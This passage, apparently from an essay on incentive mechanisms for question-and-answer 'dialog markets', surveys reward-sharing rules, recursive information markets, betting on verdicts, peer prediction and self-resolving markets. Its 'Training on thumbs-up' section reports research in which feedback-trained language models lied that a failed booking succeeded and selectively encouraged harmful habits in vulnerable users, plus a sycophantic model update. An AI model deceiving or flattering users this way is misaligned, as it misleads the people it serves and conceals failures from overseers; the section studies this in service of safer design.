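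Under the proportional-share rule, the asker divides the money according to how much value each round added. Waiting again earns $25 in the example with complements, and with substitutes everybody still answers at once. But the asker now has to put a number on each addition, a hard judgment she could avoid when she only had to choose a best answer. In *Designing incentives for online question-and-answer forums*, the journal version, Jain, Chen and Parkes (2014) showed that no rule meeting three reasonable conditions, one of which is that it ignores contributors' names, can guarantee that everyone answers immediately for every possible set of values.

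There is some sign of this pattern in the C++ forum of Naver Knowledge-iN, a Korean site where askers could choose several best answers. They chose the last answer 69% of the time and the one before it 51%. That fits the idea that late answers build on earlier ones, but it would also happen if people stopped answering after a good reply. Ought's workspace would reduce the problem by recording who added each note, so a latecomer couldn't take credit for the whole answer. Contributors might still hold back a fact until someone else had made it valuable.

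### When leaving out a fact pays

Jain and colleagues assumed that the asker always recognizes what a fact is worth to her. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) showed how she can misjudge it even if she reasons perfectly and nobody lies.

Their example gives only probabilities, but it could describe the eye operation. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 10% chance that surgery would leave her with lasting trouble seeing at night. A contributor knows of a study that would raise her estimate to 40%. He also knows that the surgeons in the study used an older method, and learning both facts would bring her estimate to 20%.

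To put a value on each fact, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh score her estimate x by its logarithm. She gets log x if the trouble occurs and log(1 − x) if it doesn't, so a confident mistake costs her a lot. When she rates a fact straight after reading it, she compares the scores she now expects from her new and old estimates. For the study alone, the gain is

0.4 log(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.31,

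using natural logarithms. For both facts together, it is

0.2 log(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.04.

The contributor earns seven times as much by leaving out the correction. (The paper gives the gains as log 4 and log 2, which apply only if the event happens, but averaging over both outcomes leaves the order the same.) Yet someone who knew both facts would see that the study alone had made her estimate worse:

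0.2 log(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 log(0.6/0.9) ≈ −0.05.

So she would pay the most for a true note that left her worse informed than before.

Sellers of information face a related problem called the inspection paradox. A buyer can't tell what a fact is worth until she has seen it, and once she has seen it, she doesn't need to pay for it. In an earlier design called the Information Bazaar, a language model reads the offers for her and shows her only what it buys. This solves the paradox but not the problem of the missing correction, because a model that reads only about the study will rate it as highly as she would.

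In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's solution, the recursive inspection protocol, the model submits "Should I buy this?" to the market as a new question. Someone can then offer to sell the fact about the older method. A second model decides whether that fact is worth buying, and it can also query the market, down to some fixed depth. The decisions then return up the chain to the original question. This closely resembles Ought's plan to open a second dialog about how much a contribution is worth.

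The details of the chain matter. In another of their examples, a buyer is choosing between raw legumes, rice and boiled legumes. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, and another offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins, as advice on whether the first fact is worth buying. If the buyer uses the second fact only to decide whether to buy the first, and then loses it, she will avoid legumes and eat rice. Under the recursive protocol, she keeps everything she bought along the way, so she can choose boiled legumes, the healthiest option.

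They proved that a buyer who doesn't yet know what the market will offer can expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other that stops her from using facts she hasn't paid for. The proof assumes that she reasons ideally and starts with accurate expectations about what sellers might offer. Her purchases still won't be the best possible in hindsight, because she could always have saved money by buying the final fact without the advice about whether to buy it.

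For training AI systems, where producing information is expensive, they propose a different rule. Copies of a model add facts one after another until adding more has no expected gain for any of them. The evaluator then uses everything she has learned to work out how much each fact improved her decision. In the surgery example, the study would earn −0.05 and the correction about 0.09, adding up to their combined value of 0.04. The contributor who left out the correction would lose money, and whoever supplied it would be paid.

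But this rule can also discourage people from offering good advice. Suppose one cheap fact supports the right choice, a second cheap fact seems to refute it, and a third shows that the refutation is mistaken but costs 100 to produce, far more than the decision is worth. Nobody will pay for the third, so nobody gains by offering the first. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge this problem and hope to prove a limit on how much such cases can cost. They have built a working server for the recursive protocol but don't report a trial with real buyers.

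A dialog market could adopt the main idea without the full mechanism by asking for the rating only after giving other contributors time to point out what is missing and a reward for doing so. In the surgery example, this changes which note the woman should pay for. It won't help if everyone who knows about the older method wants her to avoid surgery.

### Training on thumbs-up

A program that learns from askers' ratings can discover things to exploit that nobody planned. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly retrained language models on conversations rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, with other language models playing the users.

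In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a harmful habit and approved of replies that encouraged it. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well almost all the time in most of the settings.

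The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting responsive to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else suitable advice. The average rating would not have revealed this, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

Askers face this danger more than appointed evaluators do. A contributor who doesn't know which evaluator will read a note can only exploit weaknesses that most evaluators share. In a dialog, the asker is the judge, and the contributor has been questioning her. The contributor can use what he learns, such as what she is afraid of and whom she trusts, to give her good advice, but he can also use it to please her.

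Williams and colleagues tried to fix the problem, with mixed results. In the setting about harmful habits, adding safety examples made little difference, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking task it led the assistant to replace lies about tickets with a subtler tactic, talking users out of traveling.

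All of these users were simulated, and the researchers call one of their four settings unrealistic. The experiments show what training on approval can produce when some people reward bad advice, but not how many real people reward it.

OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with real users. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened its main reward signal.

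*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI released it anyway because users in trials had rated it well. OpenAI thus wrongly followed the askers' ratings over the judgment of its appointed evaluators. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This is the company's own account of an update that combined several changes, so it can't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also concerns a model from 2025, and newer ones may flatter their users more or less.

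Longer-term signals also have problems. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains a model on the heart symbols that users attach to replies, partly because hearts correlate with long-term measures such as whether people keep using the service. But people may well keep returning to an adviser who flatters them. *Feedback by Design* (2026) points out that developers still learn mostly from coarse signals, such as a thumbs up or down for a whole reply, and proposes letting users highlight and comment on particular passages. That would suit a dialog market, where the woman may want to praise the question about night driving and object to the note on cost. Contributors would learn more precisely what she liked, which could help them improve their answers or flatter her.

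### Questions an asker can settle

An asker's rating is most reliable when she can test the answer before rating it, as with the spreadsheet formula. Her rating is also hard to replace when the question is about her own preferences. If a contributor claims to have understood what bothers her about wearing glasses, only she can say whether that is true. When she has to try the advice first, the market should wait for the result where it can. It also needs a rule for askers who never reply. If silence counts as approval, contributors will prefer askers who are likely to forget to reply.

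The asker also has to have no financial stake in her rating. On Google Answers, a low star rating didn't save the asker any money, because she had agreed to the price in advance. A dialog market could copy this by never returning unspent money to an asker whose rating sets the rewards.

Average ratings from many askers can help the market choose contributors, as they apparently did on Google Answers, provided the askers are real. A $2 question there cost the asker $2.50 with the listing fee, and the researcher received $1.50. A researcher who secretly posed as an asker could therefore have given himself a five-star rating for a net cost of $1. Extra accounts can't have been hard to open, since Chen and colleagues used a new username for every question. A dialog market could weight each asker's ratings by the fees she has paid, which would at least make a false reputation expensive. But this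 would also give more influence to people who can afford expensive questions.

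## Bets settled by a later verdict

An ophthalmologist, a trusted optometrist or the woman herself could give a good verdict on a note about night driving, but none of them will study every note in the workspace. Other people can read the notes and bet on what the verdict would be. The system picks a few notes at random, asks the judge about those, settles the bets on them and refunds the rest. Nobody knows in advance which notes the judge will see, so bettors have a reason to think about all of them. If the judge reviews 5% of the notes, each verdict supports estimates for twenty notes.

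Bets settled by a later verdict serve the same purpose as the reward prediction that Ought planned, but with bettors in place of a single program. A nurse who has looked after hundreds of patients might see that a program has underrated a note because its author is new, and she can make money by correcting the estimate.

### Shares, prices and scores

*Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson 1990) builds such bets from pairs of coupons. A bank sells a pair for $10. One coupon pays $10 if it rains on Monday, and the other pays $10 if it doesn't. The bank takes no risk, because exactly one coupon in each pair will pay. Mary can buy a pair, keep the "no rain" coupon and sell the other to John. If rain coupons trade at $3.20, the price implies a 32% chance of rain.

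In a dialog market, a share might pay $1 if the ophthalmologist upholds a claim and nothing if she rejects it. Suppose shares cost 60 cents and a bettor thinks the claim has an 80% chance of being upheld. If he spends $100 on about 167 shares, he gains $66.67 if the ophthalmologist upholds the claim and loses $100 if she rejects it. His expected profit is 0.8 × $66.67 − 0.2 × $100 = $33.33. If his buying pushes the price up, he will stop when it matches his estimate, at 80 cents, because another share would have no expected profit.

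A market can also ask people for probabilities and pay them by a scoring rule, a formula that compares each forecast with the outcome. The most obvious formula, which pays a forecaster in proportion to the probability she gave to what actually happened, encourages her to exaggerate. If it pays $10 times that probability and she believes 80%, she earns $6.80 on average by reporting 80% and $8 by reporting 100%.

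A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can't expect to do better than by reporting what she believes. One proper rule pays $10 × (1 − e²), where e is the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting "upheld" as 1 and "rejected" as 0. This is what a forecaster who believes 80% can expect from it:

| Forecast | Payment if upheld | Payment if rejected | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $8.40 | $6.40 | $8.00 |
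| 80% | $9.60 | $3.60 | $8.40 |
| 90% | $9.90 | $1.90 | $8.30 |
| 100% | $10.00 | nothing | $8.00 |

Someone who believes the probability is p and reports r expects 10 × [1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²] dollars. Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when r = p, so she expects the most money when she reports what she believes.

Under this rule, someone who knows nothing can report 50% and collect $7.50. A market can avoid that by paying each forecaster the difference between her score and the previous forecaster's. Moving the forecast from 60% to 80% then earns $1.20 if the ophthalmologist upholds the claim and costs $2.80 if she rejects it, for an average gain of 40 cents if 80% is the correct probability. The payments add up to the last forecast's score minus the opening forecast's, so a sponsor who opens the market at 50% pays at most $2.50, however many people take part. Hanson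 later designed a version that uses logarithms instead of squares.

### A wager between two arguers

In *Of arguments and wagers* (2014), Christiano combined betting with debate. Alice and Bob disagree, and both want to convince Judy, who has little time and may not understand the subject. She asks each of them to bet $100 that they will convince her. If one refuses, she can treat the question as settled. If both accept, she listens to their arguments, and the one she agrees with wins the bet, so they are betting on what Judy will come to believe rather than on the facts.

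Judy can learn more by varying the odds. Alice and Bob might each be willing to risk $200 to win $100, which makes sense for anyone who sees at least a two-thirds chance of winning. They can't both be right about their chances, and Judy can profit by accepting both bets. She collects $200 from the loser and pays the winner $100, so she keeps $100 whoever wins. This pays for her time without giving her a reason to favor one side.

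Judy learns little from small bets, because Alice might risk ten cents to win one cent just for a chance to persuade her. Christiano therefore wanted to keep raising the stakes. As they rise, the odds that Alice and Bob will accept may almost meet, and Judy can then use those odds as her estimate without hearing the case. If the odds stay apart, the profit from the gap will eventually cover the cost of her time, and she hears the arguments.

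At these stakes, the side with the better argument should gain. Suppose Judy would side with Alice nine times in ten after listening to both. Alice then expects 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $200 = $70, and Bob expects 0.1 × $100 − 0.9 × $200 = −$170. If Bob knows how weak his argument is, he should decline the bet, and Alice wins without using any of Judy's time. In a debate for a fixed prize, Bob would have risked only his effort. But Alice's advantage depends on Judy recognizing the better argument.

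Judy may be unable to follow the whole case, so Christiano also let people bet on parts of it. If Alice summarizes a study and Bob replies that its analysis is too flawed to use, they can bet on which statement Judy would find more helpful. Judy gets either odds to use in the main argument or a fee for hearing the smaller argument. She has to read each claim as she would have understood it at the start, so Bob can't call an algorithm "efficient" and then win by explaining that experts use the word in a technical sense.

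In a long argument, points that are each worth a minute of Judy's time can replace dollars. Anyone who runs out of points can make no more claims. To limit the role of luck, Christiano suggested that with N similar claims, the stake on each should be at most 1/√N of the total supply. With 60 points and 100 claims, the limit is six points per claim. The bets can then cover claims that would take ten hours to judge, although Judy has set aside only one hour.

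Alice and Bob also have a reason to settle early, since Judy profits from any gap between their odds. If each thinks they have a 60% chance of winning, they might both do better by consulting an expert and then adjusting their odds.

One reader objected that even if he were 99% sure of something, he probably wouldn't accept 80-to-1 odds, because an opponent's willingness to bet against him would suggest he had missed something. This caution is sensible, but it means the odds may understate what confident people know.

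Another reader argued that the odds would depend on whether Alice or Bob was richer and more willing to take risks. Christiano replied that it is enough for one of them to risk as much as Judy's time is worth. If the people who expect to convince her can't afford that, the only solution he saw was for Judy to risk some of her own time by giving everyone a budget of minutes to bet with.

The same reader worried that when a question has more than two possible answers, Alice and Bob could cooperate to mislead Judy. Christiano agreed that the plan needs somebody to argue for the truth, and said he was relying on some experts wanting to. In a dialog market, two surgeons could bet heavily on which laser technique is better without mentioning the option of keeping the glasses. Letting everyone bet would help if someone who favors glasses is paying attention.

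Reality.eth's *Fees and payments* describes a related system, in which people back answers with deposits. Anyone can replace an answer by depositing at least twice as much as the previous person. Those who gave wrong answers lose their deposits to the next person who gave the right one. If deposits start at $1 and double each time, the eighth is $128. If an arbitrator charges $100, this is the first deposit large enough to make it worthwhile for the person whose answer was replaced to buy a ruling. Judy's fee comes out of the gap between two bets, but here the person who requests the ruling pays for it. Someone who has the right answer but doesn't have $100 to spare could therefore lose.

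### Bets on moderators and speakers

Wei Dai proposed adding bets to the virtual moderation Christiano had described. A program would set the opening odds that a moderator would approve each comment. People who thought the odds were wrong could bet against them, and the moderators would review the comments with the most disagreement.

Good opening odds save money. Under the scoring rule above, moving a forecast from 50% to a correct 80% costs the sponsor 90 cents on average. If the program starts at 80%, the forum doesn't have to pay anyone for that move. The moderators would still have to review some uncontested comments at random. Otherwise a group could push up the price of a worthless comment that nobody else was watching, without risking a loss.

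The betting part of the plan came from Buterin's *Applications of Security Deposits and Prediction Markets* (2015), which credited Vlad Zamfir with developing many of the ideas. In one such scheme, an upvote is a bet at even odds that the moderator would approve a post, and a downvote is a bet that he wouldn't. If people stake $40 on approval and $30 against it, the system can match only $30 from each side, so every upvoter risks 75 cents of each dollar offered. The moderator might rule on fewer than one post in ten thousand, and the system refunds the bets on the rest. This works better for removing obvious spam than for ranking comments by taste, because members are guessing what the moderator would approve rather than reporting what they like.

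On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson applied a similar idea to live discussion. One person speaks at a time while the audience bets on a question whose answer will become known later. Each speaker's reward depends on how much more informative the prices become during their turn. Speakers can take equal turns, as in a debate, or bid for the floor in an auction. The winning bidder should be whoever expects to add the most information per second. Turns have to be long enough for listeners to work out what a remark implies and place their bets.

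Until the answer is known, though, confident prices look informative even when they are wrong. If a claim is true, a demagogue who moves its price from 50% to 20% would collect as much before then as an honest speaker who moves it to 80%. Listeners who will lose money if they are wrong have some reason to resist the demagogue, but they may instead bet on how they expect the rest of the audience to react.

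A reader of the blog suggested paying only for movement in the direction that turns out to be right. Under the $10 scoring rule, a speaker who moved the price from 50% to 80% would earn $2.10 if the claim proved true and owe $3.90 if it didn't. In a dialog market, payment would have to wait for a verdict, which most notes never receive.

### What a rare verdict is worth to a bettor

The bettor who expected to make $33.33 from her $100 can profit only if the ophthalmologist gives a verdict. If 5% of notes are audited and bets on the rest are refunded, her expected profit is 5% of $33.33, or $1.67. That is very poor pay if it took her an hour to work out that the chance was 80% and not 60%. If the judge ruled on one note in ten thousand, her expected profit would be a third of a cent.

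She could bet more, but to expect $15 for her hour, she would have to stake $900, and other people would have to take the other side at the same price. Her money would also be tied up until the system decided whether to order a verdict, so the system should draw the audits as soon as betting closes.

Large stakes also give bettors a reason to corrupt the judge. The $900 would buy 1,500 shares, worth $1,500 or nothing depending on the verdict. If the ophthalmologist charges $100 for the hour, a bettor could offer her several times that and still profit. She might also bet secretly on her own verdicts. In the discussion of Wei Dai's proposal, Christiano was optimistic that people who disagreed could be made to stake enough to pay for moderation. He found it harder to see how to deal with bettors who had influence over the moderators.

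Hanson's "audit lottery" pays for occasional verdicts without requiring a larger initial stake. In his example, a bet on the weather has $10 in it, and the judge can take at most 10%, or $1, but charges $5. The market therefore gambles the whole $10 on a one-in-five chance of $50. If it wins, the judge's 10% is $5, which covers the fee. If it loses, every coupon is worthless and nobody needs a verdict.

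At a 5% audit rate, the lottery would restore the bettor's expected profit to $33.33, before the judge's fee. But she would have a 4% chance of collecting about $3,333 and a 96% chance of losing her $100. Hanson thought aversion to this kind of risk was the main limit on his method, and suggested that bettors could insure themselves by taking the other side of the lottery.

The designer could also subsidize the betting. If 5% of notes were audited, the designer could multiply the scoring rule's payments by twenty. A bettor who correctly moved a forecast from 60% to 80% would then expect $8 from each verdict, or 40 cents per note on average. She would need a $56 deposit to cover her loss if the verdict was a rejection. The designer would pay at most $2.50 per note on average, but that could add up to $1,250 for Ought's 500 Wikipedia edits, when the whole pledge was $100. Rare audits would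 save the evaluator time, but bettors would still have to spend time predicting her verdicts.

A subsidy can also reward people for producing rubbish. If every new note opens at 50%, an author can write a worthless note, bet that the judge will reject it, and collect an average of $2.50 for correcting the price. Buterin's requirement that authors bet on their own contributions would remove this profit if the initial bet were large enough. Opening unknown authors' notes at a low price would also reduce the profit.

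More of the bets would be settled if verdicts took less work. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a language model check each piece of evidence by default, and that people who disagree stake money on a dispute. A dialog market could treat notes the same way, although bettors would then mostly be predicting the model's verdicts.

Programs could also bet. If a language model can assess a note for ten cents, an expected $1.67 is a good return, and it can assess hundreds of notes in an afternoon. But the designer can't assume that any given model will be accurate enough. The language models that judged debates for Carro and colleagues varied widely in accuracy, and predicting one ophthalmologist's opinion of a note is a different skill from judging facts. The best test would be to score each program on how well it predicts verdicts she has already given.

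### An experiment with one trusted researcher

*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, Part 2 (2019), reports an experiment on how well people can predict a careful judge. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the accuracy of books, picked ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution. One was that Britain's laws had favored industrialization more than those of continental Europe. She spent three minutes on a first estimate for each claim. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. She studied eight of the ten claims, chosen at random, over six hours.

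Most of the 19 main forecasters were already interested in forecasting, and the organizers had recruited them through forecasting sites and events linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. Their combined forecasts had an average logarithmic score of −0.5, where 0 is perfect. That is roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to something that then happened. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored about −4, roughly the score for giving it a 5% chance. A second group, recruited from a site for paid online tasks, did about as badly.

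The forecasts were good, but using the 19 forecasters cost 20% more per question than asking Van Nostrand directly. Part 1 of the same report estimates that a dollar spent on them bought about 72% as much information as a dollar spent on her. These figures imply that the forecasters supplied about 86% as much information per question as her own research. The method could cover more questions than she had time for, but it didn't save money.

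It might with fewer forecasters. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each question. If everyone cost the same, two forecasters would have cost about an eighth as much as Van Nostrand. But the first person to answer most of the questions was also one of the best forecasters, so two people chosen at random might have done worse.

The organizers called the project an exploration because it was small and they changed parts of it along the way. They added the second group after the main experiment and didn't tell its members whose judgment they were predicting, so the comparison between the groups is unfair. They also doubled the forecasters' payments after seeing the results, because the original scoring had been too harsh.

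Van Nostrand read the forecasters' sources and arguments before reaching her conclusions, although the organizers had removed explicit predictions and opinions. So the forecasters could have influenced the verdicts they were trying to predict. She later saw the full forecasts and changed none of her conclusions. She also spent another three hours on each of two claims and reconsidered the others a week later, and her judgments were highly consistent. This suggests that the forecasters were predicting stable judgments, but it doesn't show that she was right about the Industrial Revolution.

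The biggest limitation for a dialog market is that the judge ruled on eight claims out of ten. The forecasters also received a base payment, so the experiment can't show whether people would work as hard with their own money at stake and a 5% chance of a verdict.

### Bets on whether studies replicate

Prediction markets have a firmer basis when an experiment settles the bets. *Gambling Can Save Science!* (2015), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, described a market set up by economists at the Stockholm School of Economics. Traders bet on which psychology papers would fail to replicate, meaning a repeat of the study would not find the original result.

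A later post, *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018), reports that Camerer and colleagues tried to repeat 21 social science studies from the journals *Nature* and *Science*. They ran a prediction market before the new experiments, and according to the post it predicted very well which studies would replicate. The post's author is a colleague of Hanson's and openly enthusiastic about his idea, but this was a real test of the market because nobody knew the outcomes when the bets were placed.

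It shows that betting can work on technical questions that most people couldn't judge for themselves, but the conditions were unusually good. The researchers planned to repeat every study, so traders didn't have to discount their winnings for the chance that a study would never be checked, and placing a bet didn't change what the new experiment would find. A dialog market could use such bets for a claim about complication rates if a new trial was already under way, but no experiment will settle how much a particular note helped the woman with the glasses.

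### Predicting the judge's mistakes

The wording of a bet matters more when an evaluator's opinion settles it instead of an experiment. Bettors may argue about what "good" means if the question is "Is this a good note?", so it's better to give them something definite to predict, such as "Will the ophthalmologist value this note at more than $2 after an hour's study?" Hanson suggested letting judges declare a question too vague, so that people could make bets that count only if the question gets an answer.

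Bettors also must not be able to change the answer. Hossain and colleagues point out that a trader in an ordinary prediction market can't affect the result, so her belief about the event and her belief about how the market will settle are the same. In their design, evidence from traders decides the result, so a trader might profit by withholding some of hers. A dialog market has this problem whenever contributors bet, because the ophthalmologist bases her verdict partly on what they have written. Someone who has bet on surgery has a reason not to mention a worse complication rate he knows of. The market could ban people from betting on dialogs they contribute to, but this would exclude some of the best-informed bettors.

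Enough bettors must know something that the price doesn't already reflect. If they all rely on the same upvotes as the reward predictor, they will reproduce its mistakes. Better information will come only from people who read the notes and check the sources, and they need to expect enough profit to cover their time.

Even a market of careful experts predicts only the judge's verdict. In one test by Wen and colleagues, evaluators approved wrong answers 65% of the time. A bettor who knew that rate, and knew that an answer was wrong, should still buy shares in it at any price below 65 cents. The market would then pay her for predicting the evaluators' mistake, and its price would make the wrong answer look more likely to be right than not.

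To expose some of these mistakes, Hanson suggested opening separate markets on the same claim with different judges. If shares cost 70 cents with a surgeon as judge and 50 cents with an optometrist, bettors expect the two to judge differently, and the designer should find out why. He also proposed "appeals" markets on what a more careful group would decide later. Part of the first judge's fee would go into bets that her verdict would survive, so she would lose money if she judged carelessly.

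The organizers of the 2019 experiment considered asking forecasters both what the evaluator would conclude and what they themselves believed. A forecaster who accurately predicts the ophthalmologist's verdict but disagrees with it may know something she doesn't. The market could show her that forecaster's reasons before she gives her verdict, or send the note to a second judge.

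## Bets and reports scored without a verdict

Some bets can never get a verdict. If the woman with the glasses decides against surgery, nobody will see how the operation would have gone for her. Other questions have answers that only one person can observe, such as how often a former patient sees halos around lights.

Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways of paying for honest answers to such questions. Their common idea is to score each person's report against other people's. Two people who look carefully at the same thing should see something similar, so one person's honest report is evidence about what the other will honestly report.

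### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme rewards two people for giving the same answer. In a 2004 computer game by Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish, two players saw an image and scored when their labels matched. Lehmann illustrates the scheme's weakness with a picture of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognizes the species does better to type "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

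Paying people to agree can also reward them for giving the same false answer. Suppose one in five notes in a dialog market contains a serious error. A careful reader finds the error in 60% of those notes, and wrongly believes that 10% of the sound notes contain one. Nora and Omar read the same note separately, and each gets $1 if their answers match.

Nora finds what looks like an error. Readers report errors in 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20% of notes. Those reports are correct in 12% of notes, so there is a 12/20 = 60% chance that her error is real. The chance that Omar also finds one is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40%. She therefore expects 40 cents for reporting the error and 60 cents for calling the note fine. If Omar finds the same error, he faces the same choice, so both may approve a note that each thinks is probably wrong.

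### Treating a report as a prediction

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, treats Nora's answer as a forecast of Omar's. If she reports an error, the system records a 40% forecast that he will report one too. If she reports none, it records 15%, the correct chance for a reader who found nothing. It then scores the forecast against Omar's answer with a proper scoring rule.

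Under the $10 rule used earlier for bets, Nora expects $7.60 if she reports the error she found and $6.98 if she hides it. If she found nothing, she expects $8.73 for saying so and $8.10 for inventing an error. In both cases she expects more money from an honest report, provided Omar is honest too.

But the system needs information about how common errors are and how often readers find them. The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, gets this information from the participants. Everyone gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. This favors honesty because someone who has found an error expects more people to find it than someone who hasn't does. Nora therefore expects the others to underestimate how common her answer will be.

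Prelec's version needs a large group, but a later version works with a few people. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) give its payment rule in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. If Nora's answer matches Omar's, she earns 1/b, where b is the probability Omar gave to that answer. She also earns a score for her own prediction of his answer.

Suppose the first part is paid in dollars. If Nora reports the error, Omar matches her 40% of the time. When he does, he has given that answer a probability of 40%, so she gets $2.50. Her expected payment is 0.4 × $2.50 = $1. If she hides the error, he matches her 60% of the time, but a reader who found nothing gives "fine" a probability of 85%, so a match earns her only $1.18. Her expected payment is then 0.6 × $1.18, or about 71 cents.

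Bayesian markets, which the economist Aurélien Baillon proposed in 2017, turn the same difference in expectations into a trade. Suppose an asset pays $1 times the share of other readers who report an error. Nora thinks it is worth 40 cents, and a reader who found nothing thinks it is worth 15. At a price of 25 cents, Nora wants to buy and the other reader to sell. People who report an error can only buy, and people who report none can only sell, so each has to answer honestly to make the trade they want.

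All of this assumes that participants start with the same beliefs and draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. Lehmann notes that people often start with very different beliefs. A reader who thinks errors are rare may find one and still expect nobody else to report it.

### Agreeing to say nothing

Honesty is a stable choice in these schemes, but it isn't the only one. Nora and Omar could agree to call every note fine without reading any. The truth serum figures in the table include $10 scores for predictions.

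| Payment rule | Nora reports the error she found | Nora hides it | Average if both are honest | Each earns if both always say "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | $0.40 | $0.60 | $0.76 | $1.00 |
| Peer prediction | $7.60 | $6.98 | $8.50 | $9.78 |
| Truth serum for small groups | $8.60 | $8.31 | $9.50 | $11.00 |

Game theorists call such a pattern an uninformative equilibrium because neither reader can gain by being the only one to abandon it, and the reports contain no information about the note.

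The problem is worse when reading takes effort. Under peer prediction, if Omar reads carefully, Nora can skip the reading, always say "fine", and still average $8.38. Reading the note would raise her average by only 12.5 cents. If reading takes $2.50 worth of her time, the system has to multiply the differences between payments by twenty to make up for it.

Lehmann describes an experiment in which online workers played a simple peer prediction game for many rounds. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while workers on a fixed fee reported more honestly. The fixed fee had an unusual advantage because the game made coordination easy and honesty took no effort. But a dialog market would also bring the same people together repeatedly.

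Tests of the truth serum look better, though most of them don't test its payments. Researchers usually tell participants that honesty will maximize their earnings, without explaining how the scoring works. In one study, people who had to give real money donated 44% of their earnings. People answering a hypothetical question said they would donate 77%, but this fell to 47% among those told that honesty paid. Lehmann thinks the claim itself produces much of the effect, and points out that it can be untrue, because honesty pays best only if other people are honest too. He doesn't yet recommend any of these mechanisms for use in science, policy or business.

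Ezra Karger and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they changed whom people had to predict. They asked 1,284 people to make forecasts, and told one group that they would earn most by matching a team of "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. This group was about as accurate as people scored on the real outcomes. But the researchers also scored the superforecasters on real outcomes, so the experiment shows that forecasts can be scored against those of a well-informed group instead of the truth. It is weaker evidence about two ordinary groups predicting each other.

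### A market that stops at random

Osipov and Osipov (2022), in *From prediction markets to interpretable collective intelligence*, call a market self-resolving if it divides gains and losses using only its internal state. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that uses the last participant's report in place of the true outcome.

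People arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and reports a probability. After each report, the market closes with a small probability α. The last k people receive a flat fee, and everyone else receives

r ln(q/q′) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q′)),

where q is the person's forecast, q′ is the one just before it, and r is the last forecast in the market.

Suppose Nora raises the probability of an error from 50% to 70%, and each unit of score is worth $10. She earns $1.67 if the last forecast is 80% and loses $1.72 if it is 40%. On average, she does best by reporting what she expects the last forecast to be.

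Nora's score depends on the last person's forecast, so her best report may differ from what she believes. If he can't see her report, she should move it towards the opinion everybody started with. If he can see it, she may gain by exaggerating, because her report makes him more certain and confident forecasts that agree earn more than hesitant ones. Srinivasan and colleagues reduce both incentives to misreport by putting many informed people between Nora and the last person. Their evidence outweighs her influence on his forecast, which makes it a reasonable substitute for the truth.

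The number needed depends mostly on how informative each person's evidence is. With readers like Nora and Omar, the theorem guarantees that honesty is best if the last report comes at least 23 places after hers. Fewer might be enough, since the theorem doesn't show that 23 is the minimum. To score about 20 readers and pay 23 a flat fee, the designer would set α to 1/43, and the market would last for 43 reports on average. That many reports might be reasonable for a claim that matters to thousands of patients, but it is far too many for a note worth $2.

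Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honest reporting is then an equilibrium. They assume that participants share the same initial beliefs, reason perfectly, care only about average earnings and report once. They also assume that each person's evidence is informative and, once the truth is fixed, independent of everyone else's. If everybody repeats the same forecast, they earn nothing because nobody changes it, which removes much of the appeal of saying "fine" every time. Everybody reporting the opposite of what they believe is also an equilibrium, but it seems unlikely to arise by accident.

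Independence is the most worrying assumption for a dialog market. If all 43 readers rely on the same mistaken review article, the last forecast will repeat the article's mistake, and the market will pay the people who moved the forecast towards it. The model also assumes that people get their evidence without effort, while a reader in a real market has to spend time checking a note. Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiment and consider tests the most important next step.

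*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) finds the design promising but points out how powerful the last trader is. Random closing helps because nobody knows that they are last until it is too late to exploit it. This protection is weaker in a market that anyone can join, because someone who controls half the accounts has roughly an even chance of making the last report and can use it to reward forecasts from their other accounts. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several final forecasts or, if the designer has enough trusted people, placing them at the end, which would make the market depend on trusted participants again.

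### A market joined to a chat

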